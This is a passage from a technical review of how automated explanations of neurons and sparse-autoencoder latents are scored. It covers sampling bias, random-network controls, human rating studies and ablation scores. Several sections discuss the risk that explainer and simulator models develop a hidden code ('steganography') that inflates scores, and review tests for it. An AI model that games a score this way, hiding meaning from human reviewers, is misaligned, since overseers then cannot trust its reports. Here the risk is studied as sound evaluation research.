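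Another of their experiments shows that sampling causes this specific weakness without ruining the score in general. They took the output neurons of an image classifier, whose correct labels are known, and measured how consistently each metric ranked correct neuron-label pairs above incorrect ones. A perfect ranking scores 1. With 1,000 ordinary classes, correlation scored 0.9998 on all the data and 0.9993 with top-and-random sampling. After they added broader categories and matching neurons, correlation still scored 0.94 on all the data but only 0.44 with sampling. Sampling barely affected how well correlation separated ordinary classes, but made it much less accurate once it also had to separate a class from the broader category that contains it.

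OpenAI's test scores every token in ten excerpts, about 640 tokens compared with the 50 inputs in this test, so it has more chances to catch a false prediction. But if the words that an explanation wrongly includes are rare, 640 tokens may still include none of them.

Oikarinen and colleagues attribute the low F1 scores that Huang and colleagues found among high-scoring explanations to the bias towards broad explanations. That bias can account for the precision of 0.64, but not for the recall of 0.50. Recall is probably low because an explainer that sees only a neuron's top excerpts tends to leave out whatever the neuron responds to more weakly, and those weaker activations seldom appear in the excerpts used for scoring either. The Missing Labels Test removes labels from top inputs as often as from others, so scoring on a top-and-random sample detects its omissions more easily than real ones.

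### Finding the rare errors

One possible fix is to keep oversampling the top inputs but weight each random input by the large amount of ordinary text it represents. Oikarinen and colleagues note that, with proper weighting, such a sample would pass the Extra Labels Test. But reweighting can't reveal an error that isn't in the sample, so the random part would still have to be large.

How large follows from a result by Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*. With probability 1 − δ, an estimate of precision is off by at most

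√( ln(2/δ) / 2n ),

where *n* counts only the inputs that fit the explanation. (They call this quantity recall, because they treat the neuron as a classifier for the concept.) To be 95% sure of the precision to within 0.1, researchers need about 185 such inputs. If the explanation fits one random excerpt in a thousand, they would have to draw about 185,000 excerpts to find that many.

Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by writing sentences to fit each explanation, but 20 sentences per explanation only guarantee each precision estimate to within about 0.3. The average over 300 explanations is much more reliable than any single estimate, which is another reason not to read much into the correlation of −0.1.

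EleutherAI ran a similar test on latents, asking a language model to write ten examples from each of 300 explanations. For a significant fraction of the explanations, the examples failed to activate the latent. The explanations may have left out necessary context, or the model may have written poor examples.

Testing an explanation on generated text may fail to detect that it is too narrow, which is the opposite weakness to top-and-random sampling. EleutherAI's example is a latent that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". If the explanation mentions only "don't", every generated example may activate the latent, so the explanation can score well despite omitting "won't". Oikarinen and colleagues therefore recommend using generated text to measure precision and existing text to measure recall, which is what Huang and colleagues did.

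Researchers can also look for existing text on which an explanation is likely to fail. EleutherAI tried excerpts that activate a similar latent, because random counterexamples are a weak test of precision. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests each explanation on up to 50 random inactive excerpts and, separately, on up to 50 harder ones in which a similar latent is active. For the kitchen neuron, a harder excerpt might be a road sign giving distances in miles.

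### High scores from random networks

Even a correct explanation can mislead readers who assume that a high score means the unit does something important. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by scoring explanations of latents from untrained language models.

They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In some versions they replaced the trained parameters with random numbers of similar size, and in another they used the model as it was before training. They then trained sparse autoencoders on each version's activations and had Llama-3.1-70B explain 100 latents per autoencoder. They scored the explanations by fuzzing, in which a language model judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation.

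For the largest model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, the researchers also gave every token a new random list of numbers each time it appeared. Scores then fell nearly to chance.

The control suggests that random models do so well because a random network still turns the same word into similar numbers each time, and a sparse autoencoder can pick that word out. In one random version of the 6.9-billion-parameter model, a latent activated on the word "tasks" in all of its top excerpts. The explanation "the word 'tasks'" would be correct and could easily score well, but it would describe the input text rather than anything the model had learned.

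Some explanations were also too broad. For a latent whose top excerpts all activated on "small", Llama's description covered adjectives of size in general and nouns for things described by their size. In a fuzzing test, a judge would probably accept "small" as a match, and the test might never include another adjective.

Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activations were spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, while in random models latents mostly activated on one or a few tokens. Only trained models had latents that activated on many different tokens and still had high-scoring explanations. The average score did not reflect this difference between the models.

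These results show that a high average score can't establish that a model has learned the concepts in its explanations. They don't show that the explanations were false or that sparse autoencoders find nothing that comes from training, and Heap and colleagues explicitly disclaim the second conclusion. The overlap between random and trained models also depends on model size. In the smallest Pythia models, random versions scored noticeably lower than trained ones, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference in a one-layer model.

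It's also uncertain how far the result applies to OpenAI's correlation score, because fuzzing is a different test. EleutherAI found a correlation of 0.61 between simulation scores and the average of fuzzing and detection scores. Detection is a related test in which the judge decides whether a whole excerpt activates the latent. The correlation suggests that the two kinds of score agree moderately but aren't interchangeable.

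Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model and restricted the autoencoder instead. In one version, each latent's pattern had to stay close to a random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 (1 means the same direction, 0 unrelated). Its explanations averaged 0.88 accuracy, compared with 0.90 for a normal autoencoder of the same type.

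The latents in this test could still learn a good deal, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 leaves room for it and the part of the autoencoder that decides when each latent activates was free to learn. Their scores therefore don't show that near-random latents do as well as learned ones. When the researchers fixed the part that controls activation at random values, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. The scoring was also lenient because all the inactive texts were chosen at random, so an explanation as broad as "units of measurement" for the kitchen neuron would have lowered the score very little.

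## Whether people prefer the explanations that score higher

All the tests so far compare an explanation with a unit's activations, and usually a language model reads the explanation. But explanations are meant to tell people what the unit responds to, and people may interpret them differently than the simulator does.

### How an explanation could mislead only people

An explanation gets a high correlation score if it leads the simulator to predict the neuron's activations accurately, whatever a person would take it to mean. Suppose the explanation of the kitchen neuron is "baking". A person would expect the neuron to activate on "oven" and "dough". If the simulator associated baking with quantities, it would correctly predict high activations on "cup" and "pinch" instead, and the explanation would score well. In OpenAI's study, GPT-4 was both explainer and simulator, so the two could easily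 share such an association.

The extreme case is a hidden code, which Atkinson and Feucht call steganography. Such a code is unlikely to arise unless something favours it. OpenAI's researchers prompted GPT-4 to write explanations and did not train it to get high scores, so a shared misunderstanding was more likely than a code. The risk of a code grows when researchers generate many explanations and keep the highest-scoring one, or train models on those that score highest.

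An explanation that is only roughly right can also mislead. An Anthropic study in the Transformer Circuits Thread found that explanations of a language model's activations sometimes contained false claims about the model's input text. The false details usually fitted the theme of that text, so someone who had only the explanation would have little reason to doubt them.

### The contractor study

Bills and colleagues showed contractors the excerpts used for scoring, along with the neuron's real activations, and asked them to rate and rank several candidate explanations for that neuron. The contractors tended to prefer the higher-scoring explanation, and did so more consistently as the gap between the scores grew.

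An example from a later project shows why the gap matters. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, give five candidates for one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, shortened here:

| Candidate explanation | Score |
|---|---|
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" | 0.86 |
| Certain capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| Stability, reliability or doubts about quality | 0.08 |
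| Technical or context-specific words | 0.04 |
| Technical information or official documentation | 0.01 |

The neuron's top excerpts contain "ABLE", "NOTABUG" and the Italian word "stabilito", so a person can see that the explanation scoring 0.86 is the best. But that person would have little reason to prefer the one scoring 0.04 to the one scoring 0.01.

The contractors' preferences are evidence against the shared-code worry, because people would have no reason to prefer high-scoring explanations if the scores came mainly from wording that only GPT-4 understood. The preferences also support using the score to choose between candidate explanations, at least when the difference in scores is large. They give weaker support for relying on small differences, such as the gains *NeuronScope* gets by rewriting explanations.

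But preferring one candidate explanation to the others doesn't show that it is correct. If the candidates for the kitchen neuron were "numbers", "cooking verbs" and "units of measurement", both people and the simulator would rank "units of measurement" first, even though it wrongly includes miles and volts. Huang and colleagues found many such errors when they audited high-scoring explanations.

Adding the correct candidate, "kitchen measures", might not help. The contractors judged explanations on the simulator's excerpts, so they couldn't notice errors that didn't show up in those excerpts. They may also have given credit for vague explanations such as "recipes", as the correlation score does.

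The study also doesn't show whether scores can be compared across neurons. Using scores to pick out well-explained neurons assumes that a neuron with a score of 0.8 has a better explanation than one with a score of 0.5, and ranking several explanations of the same neuron doesn't test that assumption.

### Prompts and kinds of unit

Lee and colleagues compared human ratings with simulation scores for five formats for presenting the evidence to the explainer. Five of the authors did the rating. For each neuron, they saw one explanation per format without knowing which format had produced it, rated each from 1 to 5 against the neuron's activations, and picked the best. Each rater judged one neuron from each of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, which gave 240 evaluations per format. All the neurons had explanations that scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's release.

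With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the results were:

| What the explainer received | Simulation score | Average rating | Chosen as best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excerpt, then a list of active tokens | 0.293 | 4.31 | 32.5% |
| Excerpt with active tokens marked, then the list | 0.283 | 4.20 | 20.4% |
| The same, with activation values | 0.279 | 3.84 | 15.0% |
| Excerpt with active tokens marked | 0.260 | 4.05 | 17.9% |
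| OpenAI's list of all tokens and activations | 0.242 | 3.49 | 14.2% |

The simulation scores and the average ratings rank the formats in the same order, except that the third and fourth rows are swapped. Two random orderings of five items would agree this closely only about 4% of the time. With GPT-4 as the explainer, neither the ratings nor the scores differed significantly between formats. This agreement is good evidence that the score can identify a better prompt, but each figure is an average over many neurons, so the figures provide little evidence about individual explanations.

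In all five formats, people rated GPT-4's explanations higher on average than GPT-3.5's, but GPT-3.5's got higher simulation scores on this group of neurons. With OpenAI's format, for example, the average rating was 4.37 for GPT-4 and 3.49 for GPT-3.5, while the simulation scores were 0.228 and 0.242.

One possible reason is that the simulator, a version of GPT-3.5, handled explanations from a closely related model better. That would be a mild form of the shared misunderstanding. However, GPT-4's explanations scored about as well as GPT-3.5's or better on randomly chosen neurons, which counts against this. The comparison is also indirect, because raters never saw the two models' explanations side by side and each model's simulation tests used a different sample of neurons.

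Bricken and colleagues compared latents with neurons in a blind test, in which one rater scored 412 groups of examples from 162 units. The examples came from eleven evenly spaced levels of activation, because many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning if a rater looks only at their top excerpts. The researchers then had Claude explain the units and predict 540 activations for each, again using examples from the whole range. Latents scored well above neurons in both the human ratings and the test of Claude's predictions.

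This agreement is only about how latents compare with neurons as groups. A score that gave every latent 0.5 and every neuron 0 would agree with the rater just as well, but it would be no help in finding the best-explained latents. The ratings also don't directly evaluate Claude's explanations, because the rater judged how well his own hypothesis fit each unit.

### Agreement on individual latents

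*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* compares each explanation's score with its human rating. People rated how well 81 explanations fitted particular texts, on a scale from 1 ("not related to the text") to 4 (the explanation describes the activations). They rated 700 texts in all, at least five for each latent, and the researchers averaged the ratings for each latent.

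The table gives the rank correlation between these averages and each of five automatic scores. The last column converts each correlation into the chance that, of two latents picked at random, the one with the higher score also has the higher human rating. The conversion assumes that scores and ratings follow roughly bell-shaped distributions.

| Automatic score | Rank correlation with people | Chance of agreeing on a pair |
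|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | 75% |
| Simulation | 0.60 | 71% |
| Detection | 0.59 | 71% |
| Surprisal | 0.34 | 62% |
| Embedding | 0.32 | 61% |

Surprisal measures how much the explanation helps a language model predict the activating texts. Embedding converts the explanation and the texts into lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are.

Simulation scores match human preferences more often than guessing would (50%), but they differ on more than a quarter of pairs. The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the simulation figure runs from about 0.44 to 0.72, so it is unclear whether fuzzing matches human judgement better.

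Some of the disagreement arises because simulators and raters do different tasks. One latent had the explanation "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters", which scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. The simulator had to predict which parts of each URL would activate the latent, and the explanation didn't include that information. A rater who only judges whether an explanation fits a text doesn't need it. The rating scale could also favour broad explanations. For example, "units of measurement" would fit every recipe that activates the kitchen neuron.

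People and models agree more when they do the same task. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) showed a person or a language model five short texts, four of which activated a latent, and asked which was the odd one out. Paulo and Belrose did the human part themselves, on 56 latents from SmolLM2, a small language model. They found the odd one out 65% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

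The researchers then compared human accuracy on each latent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and found a rank correlation of 0.85. On a smaller set of 40 latents, two people's results correlated at 0.87 with each other, while Claude's correlated at 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's. Claude therefore agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with each other. Weaker models matched human results less closely, and Llama 3.1 8B's correlation with them was only 0.64.

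People were usually more accurate than Claude. Paulo and Belrose take this as a sign that language models are not finding complicated patterns that people can't see. This is reassuring, but the task involves no written explanations. It shows that people and models find the same latents easy to recognise, though an easily recognised latent can still have a poor explanation.

A language model can also score an explanation by reading it alongside the evidence. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this method on explanations that link what activates a latent to what the latent promotes in the output. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded each explanation from 1 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. Two researchers rated 40 of the explanations without seeing the model's grades or each other's.

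The judge's grades had rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with the two researchers' ratings, and the pass-or-fail decisions matched in 95% and 92.5% of cases. Both correlations are higher than the 0.60 for simulation, but the judge and the researchers were all assessing how convincing an explanation was. A simulator uses the explanation to make predictions, which can be wrong even when the explanation seems convincing.

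### Training on the score

A hidden code could develop in the system that Choi and colleagues built at the research lab Transluce, because no step checks that an explanation means the same to a person as it does to the simulator. They first had an explainer write many candidate explanations for each neuron, and trained a small simulator to predict activations from them. They used this simulator to pick the best candidate for each neuron in a new sample, and trained a second simulator on those. Finally, they trained a new explainer to imitate the explanations that the second simulator scored highest.

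Choi and colleagues acknowledge the risk that a trained simulator could learn patterns that connect descriptions with activations but make no sense to people, and could then give higher scores to less understandable descriptions. They suggest training the simulator to match the predictions that people make from a description.

A human expert and the trained explainer each explained the same 100 neurons. The explainer's explanations scored 0.61 on average and the expert's 0.55, and the explainer scored higher on 75 of the neurons. This reverses OpenAI's earlier finding that people explained neurons better than GPT-4 did. If the explainer led because it used wording that only the original simulator could interpret, the lead should disappear with a different simulator. With Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which had no training for this task, both averages fell, but the explainer still led by 0.38 to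 0.34.

So there is no sign that the automatic explanations scored higher by using a private code, although the two simulators come from the same family of models and may respond to explanations in similar ways. The higher scores still don't show that the automatic explanations are better for people, because nobody rated them. The expert, one of the authors, was chosen for scoring higher than three other human explainers and could use the simulator to improve each description, so the human explanations were also written to score well with the simulator. The automatic system also had more attempts, choosing the best of 25 explanations for each neuron, while the expert wrote about three.

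### People in the simulator's place

A more direct test for a hidden code is to give people the explanation and have them predict the neuron's activations. If only a language model can use the explanation, people should do badly.

*Explanations that Transfer* (2026) reports a test on latents from a system that searches medical texts. Five medical experts each read a latent's description and a passage, then judged on a four-point scale whether the passage would activate the latent. The test used 30 latents and 30 passages, half of which were activating. The experts' average answers correlated with the correct answers at 0.81. When treated as yes-or-no predictions, these averages were right for 27 passages and missed an activation in each of the other three.

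The descriptions clearly meant something to these readers, which is good evidence that they aren't written in a hidden code. However, all 30 latents came from the 60 with the highest automatic scores. Without low-scoring latents for comparison, the test can't show that people predict better when the score is higher.

It is also too small to rule out over-broad descriptions. The experts raised no false alarms on the 15 inactive passages, but if their underlying false-alarm rate were 15%, they would still raise none about 9% of the time. A 15% rate would matter a great deal for latents that are inactive on almost all text.

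### Reasons for disagreement

A low score can reflect a fault in the scoring. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), a language model graded an explainer's outputs by comparing them with existing explanations. The researchers reviewed 100 outputs with a grade of 0 and attributed only about 27% to ordinary mistakes by the explainer, 43.5% to faults in the existing explanations, and 11% to errors by the grading model. Another 18% involved latents that activate too rarely to characterise.

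The researchers were reviewing their own explainer and knew every output had failed, so they may have been generous. This score also compares two texts and doesn't use predicted activations. Still, the result shows how a model can get a lower score for disagreeing with a bad explanation.

People also reject explanations for reasons unrelated to how well they predict activations. *Automating interpretability with agents* describes a manual review of 50 explanations written by EleutherAI's automated pipeline. Nineteen failed at least one of five criteria, but only two of those were factually wrong. Three were unclear or too wordy, and seven left out what seemed to be the latent's main role, influencing the output. The correlation score does not measure a latent's effect on the output, and it doesn't penalise long or awkward wording if the simulator can use it.

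## What rating studies can and cannot show

Comparing a score with human ratings uses the ratings as the standard, but raters make mistakes too. They lose concentration, misunderstand concepts and see patterns that aren't there. The choice of inputs they are shown can also favour some explanations over others.

### Rating only the top inputs

Perhaps the most common kind of human study, according to Oikarinen and colleagues, shows raters the inputs that activate a unit most and asks whether the explanation fits them. The score is a simple share:

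score = (top inputs that fit the explanation) / (all top inputs)

This score is recall, except that only the top inputs count as activating the unit. The formula leaves out all other inputs, so false predictions can't lower the score, and the explanations "pet" and "animal" both score 1 for the pets neuron.

Every picture that fits "pet" also fits "animal", so the broader explanation never scores lower, and it scores higher whenever a top picture shows an animal that isn't a pet. If nine of the ten top pictures show pets and one shows a fox, "pet" gets 0.9 and "animal" gets 1, even if the neuron doesn't activate for any picture of a bear or monkey in the collection.

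Oikarinen and colleagues tested how well metrics rank correct explanations above incorrect ones. Recall scored 0.67 on average, and correlation over all inputs scored 0.88.

OpenAI's contractors saw random excerpts as well as top-activating ones, so their ratings did not measure recall alone. But researchers still score explanations on top inputs. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), GPT-4o describes and scores 100 randomly chosen latents for each method from their top-activating contexts, and the researchers checked its annotations against human ones. Such a check can show that GPT-4o interprets the contexts as people do. If GPT-4o and the human annotators see only top contexts, though, the check cannot show whether a description also fits text that does not activate the latent.

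### One unit, several convincing patterns

Top inputs also depend on which texts the researchers search. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues studied BERT, an early language model that turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers. They treated each position in the list as a neuron and searched four datasets, 624,712 sentences in all, for the sentences that gave it the highest values.

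For neuron 221, the top-activating sentences from the question site Quora asked about the meaning of songs. The top ones from Wikipedia passages began with dates and described historical events, and those from novels described characters taking things out of pockets and cases. Someone who saw the top sentences from only one source would have had a clear explanation and little reason to doubt it.

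To see how common this was, the researchers annotated sets of ten sentences. Some sets held a neuron's top sentences and some held random sentences, and the annotators didn't know which were which. A third kind held the top sentences for a random direction, meaning a randomly weighted combination of all 768 numbers. Two people judged each set:

| Source of the ten sentences | Both found a pattern | They disagreed |
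|---|---|---|
| A neuron | 80% | 8% |
| A random direction | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 14% | 38% |

Across the four datasets, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns. Annotators also differed in how readily they saw patterns, from 0.56 per set for one person to 1.6 for another.

People found patterns in the top sentences for random directions as often as in those for neurons, even though nobody expects a random mixture of neurons to have a function of its own. A convincing pattern in a neuron's top sentences is therefore weak evidence that the model uses that neuron to represent something.

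Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute most of the illusion to how BERT represents sentences. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be close together and share a topic. The four datasets also occupy different regions of BERT's vector space, so the sentences furthest along a direction differ between datasets.

Part of the effect disappears if researchers pool the datasets. In pairwise comparisons of datasets, the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other cases, every top sentence from one dataset activated the neuron more strongly than every top sentence from the other, so some of the conflicting patterns describe what a neuron does at moderate activations. A rater who saw only the pooled top ten would find one pattern and miss the others.

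The study doesn't show that all such patterns are illusions. For 1.9% of neuron-word pairs, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily with the neuron's activation in all four datasets. By chance, this would happen in a single dataset only 1.7% of the time, and in all four far less often. The study's neurons also differed from the MLP neurons that OpenAI explained. They were positions in BERT's final output, and each gave one value per sentence rather than one per token.

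Later papers interpret the result differently. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) describes the concepts found in different datasets as entirely unrelated, which is stronger than the original finding. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the neurons it studies may avoid the illusion because each promotes a particular next token and has top prompts from at least two parts of the Pile, a large mixed corpus. The paper concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum in only one kind of text. That is a real possibility, since van der Ben and colleagues found that changing the corpus greatly changed which latents scored well.

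### Predictions below the top

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested people's predictions instead of asking whether a description fits. Participants saw images that activate a unit strongly and images that activate it weakly, then chose which of two new images they expected to activate it more. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses on nine vision models.

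Participants became less accurate when the new images had less extreme activations. People who can recognise a unit's strongest inputs may therefore be unable to predict how it responds to more ordinary ones. The study's main finding, that larger models and datasets do not make units easier to interpret, mostly concerns these extremes.

The task involves no written explanation, so it measures whether people can grasp a unit from examples. It is also lenient, which matters for written explanations. Oikarinen and colleagues classify it as roughly measuring AUC, the chance that a random activating input fits better than a random inactive one, with ties counting half. In the collection of 100,000 pictures with 100 pets and 100 other animals, "animal" has a precision of only 0.5 for the pets neuron. But its AUC is 0.9995, because it goes wrong in this task only when the inactive picture shows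 one of the other animals.

Later work has tried to run these tests without human participants. One group used a measure of image similarity instead, and its results correlated highly with human performance. Issa, Liu and Klindt (2026) are also automating this kind of test in *AutoPsych*. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* examines the reliance on extreme activations and concludes that they are a good approximation for many purposes but miss valuable information about what a unit represents.

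For text, EleutherAI draws activating examples from every tenth of a latent's activation distribution and adds 20 random examples where the latent is inactive. This covers weak activations much better than a list of top-activating texts, but 20 random texts are too few to reveal most rare false predictions.

### Labels for all the inputs

The obvious remedy is to have people label every input, whether or not it activates the unit, and correlate the labels with the unit's activations. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents an affordable way to do this for image classifiers.

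Raters see an explanation and 15 pictures, and select the pictures that contain the concept. They don't see the neuron's activations, so they mark a bear as an animal even if the neuron doesn't respond to it, and that picture then counts against the explanation "animal". Each task costs $0.06 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, or $0.004 per picture. At that rate, having three people label 50,000 pictures for one explanation of one neuron costs $600.

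A small random sample would require fewer ratings, but it would usually contain no pictures of the concept. The 50,000 pictures come from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, so each class has about 50 pictures. A random sample of 180 has an 84% chance of containing none from a given class.

The researchers therefore use importance sampling, which draws informative pictures more often and then corrects for having done so. Write *A* for a picture's activation and *C* for its label (1 if the concept is present, 0 if not), each after subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. The correlation over all *N* pictures is the average product:

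ρ = (1/N) Σ A C

Suppose the researchers draw *n* pictures, choosing each with probability *q* instead of the uniform probability *p* = 1/N. They estimate the correlation by

ρ ≈ (1/n) Σ (p/q) A C

A picture that is ten times as likely to be drawn counts for a tenth as much. The estimate varies least from sample to sample when *q* is proportional to the size of A × C, because the pictures that contribute most to the sum are then drawn most often.

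Nobody knows the labels in advance, so the researchers estimate them with SigLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a text. They use these estimates to draw 80% of the sample and draw the other 20% uniformly. The uniform part ensures that every picture has some chance of being drawn and that none counts more than five times as much as it would in a uniform sample.

This reduced the number of pictures needed by a factor of about 13 on average, but the gain depended on how well SigLIP recognised the concept. For concepts that it recognised almost perfectly, a sample of 180 pictures had an average error of 9%, compared with 68% for a uniform sample. The errors were nearly identical, at 26.8% and 27.1%, for concepts that it recognised little better than chance.

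Importance sampling is less helpful for catching over-broad explanations of units that rarely activate. In the collection with 100 pets and 100 other animals, almost every draw under the ideal formula for "animal" would be a pet, because only pets have both a high activation and a positive label. The other animals would make up about 0.1% of the sample, the same as under uniform sampling.

"Animal" scores lower than "pet" in the full calculation because twice as many pictures fit it, so each one's standardised label is smaller (22.3, compared with 31.6 for "pet"). A good estimate therefore requires knowing how many pictures fit the explanation, and the sampled labels provide little information about that number. The problem should be milder for neurons that respond to many pictures to different degrees, as those in one of the study's two models seem to.

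### Combining unreliable ratings

The researchers estimate that Mechanical Turk raters give the wrong answer about 23% of the time. They recruited people with at least a 98% approval rate over more than 10,000 tasks, but a task takes only about 15 seconds, or one second per picture.

Errors at this rate can make ratings nearly useless for rare concepts. Suppose a concept is present in 50 of the 50,000 pictures and mistakes are equally likely on all of them. One rater would correctly mark about 38 of the 50 and wrongly mark about 11,500 others. Even a perfect explanation would have a correlation of only about 0.04. A majority vote among three raters would raise this to about 0.07. Real mistakes are less evenly spread, since few people would mistake a toaster for a dog, but the example shows why a majority vote isn't enough.

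The alternative is to use Bayes' rule, which takes into account how common the concept is. Let β be the probability that the concept is present before anyone rates the picture, η the error rate, and *s* the number of raters out of *m* who say it is present. The updated probability is

β(1 − η)^s η^(m−s) / [ β(1 − η)^s η^(m−s) + (1 − β)η^s (1 − η)^(m−s) ]

The first term covers the case in which the concept is present and m − s raters missed it. The last covers the case in which it is absent and *s* raters were wrong. With three raters and an error rate of 23%, the formula gives:

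| Raters who say "present" | Majority vote | Probability if β = 5% | Probability if β = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | present | 66% | 97% |
| 2 | present | 15% | 77% |
| 1 | absent | 1.5% | 23% |
| 0 | absent | 0.1% | 2.6% |

The researchers tried setting β to 5% for every picture and, alternatively, to a separate value that SigLIP supplied for each one. The second method mixes human and machine judgement, so two votes out of three can mean "probably absent" or "probably present", depending on SigLIP's value for that picture.

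This way of combining ratings cut the number of ratings needed per picture to about a third. Together with importance sampling, it made the study about 40 times cheaper. Evaluating 1,000 explanations with 180 pictures and three raters each cost $2,160, or $2.16 per explanation. The researchers estimate that uniform samples and majority votes would have cost about $90,000 for the same accuracy.

### The error that remains

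The estimates are still rough. The researchers tested the method on ten neurons from ResNet-50, an image classifier, using ImageNet's labels as the correct answers. With 180 pictures and three raters, the estimated correlation was off by about 25% when β was fixed and about 20% when it was set using SigLIP. At 20% error, a true correlation of 0.20 might typically come out as 0.16 or 0.24. The estimates are accurate enough to compare averages over many neurons, but not to distinguish between two similar explanations of one neuron.

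SigLIP alone, with no human ratings, had an error only about 15% larger than the mixture's, which puts it at roughly 23%. At this budget, SigLIP alone was about as accurate as human ratings alone, or slightly better. Human ratings alone were the best choice only with more than about 1,000 ratings per explanation, nearly twice as many as the study used.

Agreement between raters was also low. The researchers measured it with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

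| Raters and neurons | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Three of the researchers, ten test neurons | 0.774 |
| Mechanical Turk, the same ten neurons | 0.395 |
| Mechanical Turk, main study, ResNet-50 | 0.274 |
| Mechanical Turk, main study, ViT-B-16 | 0.191 |

The first two rows suggest that much of the noise comes from hurried or inattentive raters, because the researchers agreed far better about the same neurons. Some of it comes from the explanations themselves. One method sometimes produced the phrase "Undetermined Selectivity", which nobody can look for in a picture. Agreement was lower in the main study than in the test, so the main study's error may be larger than the test suggests. However, kappa also tends to fall when few pictures show the concept.

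### Which explanations did best

The main study compared five explanation methods on 100 random neurons from ResNet-50 and 100 from ViT-B-16, a vision transformer. Two of the methods, MAIA and DnD, use language models to write descriptions, while the other three choose concepts from fixed lists. The table gives the average correlations, with a fixed β ("people") and with SigLIP's values ("mixed"):

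| Method | ResNet-50, people | ResNet-50, mixed | ViT-B-16, people | ViT-B-16, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| DnD | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column. *Beyond Top Activations* suggests this is because Linear Explanations was the only method designed to fit the whole range of activations. The two methods based on language models concentrate on top inputs, which made their descriptions too specific. Their descriptions also varied more in quality.

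The size of Linear Explanations' lead is less certain. The method uses a SigLIP model to find its concepts, and a related SigLIP model was used to set β in the mixed columns, which could favour the method there. On ViT-B-16, its lead over CLIP-Dissect is 0.088 in the mixed column but only 0.008 in the people column, where it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43). Its lead over the other three methods is statistically significant in both columns.

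Another test supports the ranking without using these ratings. The researchers used the explanations to find ResNet-50 neurons that could serve as classifiers for classes in three other image datasets. Linear Explanations again did best on all three, though it beat CLIP-Dissect by only 0.001 on one.

Even the best averages are low. A few ViT-B-16 neurons had correlations above 0.5, including one that seems to respond only to mountain goats, but no ResNet-50 neuron came close to a very high score. One ResNet-50 neuron activates on both trains and invertebrates, which no single concept could describe. The values also depend heavily on how the researchers combined the ratings, so they are more useful for comparing methods than for measuring how much of a neuron's behaviour people understand.

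### From pictures to text

The study covers only image classifiers. Its arithmetic also applies to language models, because false predictions don't affect recall, and importance sampling and Bayes' rule work for text too. However, its figures for rating effort and error rates don't apply to text. People can judge a picture in a second, but they need longer to read a 64-token excerpt, and OpenAI's score would require them to judge every token in it.

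The ranking of methods may not hold for the latents of sparse autoencoders either. The researchers expect methods based on language models to do better on these latents, since a latent with a single meaning is easier to describe from its top inputs. Paulo and Belrose tested people on such latents in text, but their odd-one-out task, like Zimmermann and colleagues' task, used no written explanations.

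A text study would also need a substitute for SigLIP. A language model could estimate which excerpts fit an explanation, but the simulator does much the same job. If the language model's estimates also set β, the human ratings would no longer be an independent check on the simulator. Researchers could avoid this by using a fixed β, but would then need to collect more ratings.

They could also choose excerpts without a model, by drawing those with unusual activations more often. On pictures, this worked much better than uniform sampling, but not as well as using SigLIP. For a sparse latent, though, the 80% of excerpts not drawn uniformly would mostly be ones that activate it. In a sample of 180, only 36 would be drawn uniformly. If an explanation wrongly fits one excerpt in a thousand, the chance that those 36 include such an excerpt is about 3.5%.

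## Replacing a neuron with its simulated activations

Correlation scores and human ratings don't measure how much a neuron matters to the model on a given token. The ablation score of Bills and colleagues accounts for this by weighting each error by its effect on the output. Atkinson and Feucht call the ablation score, not the correlation score, the gold standard.

### From an explanation to an ablation score

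The test begins like correlation scoring, with the simulator's predicted level for every token. The researchers then:

1. rescale the levels to the neuron's real range of activations;
2. run the subject model on the excerpts, overwriting the neuron's activation on every token with the rescaled prediction;
3. compare the next-token probabilities with those from a normal run, one token at a time, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ;
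4. repeat steps 2 and 3 with the neuron held at its mean activation on every token;
5. average each set of divergences over all the tokens and compute the score:

ablation score = 1 − (average divergence with simulated activations) / (average divergence with the mean activation)

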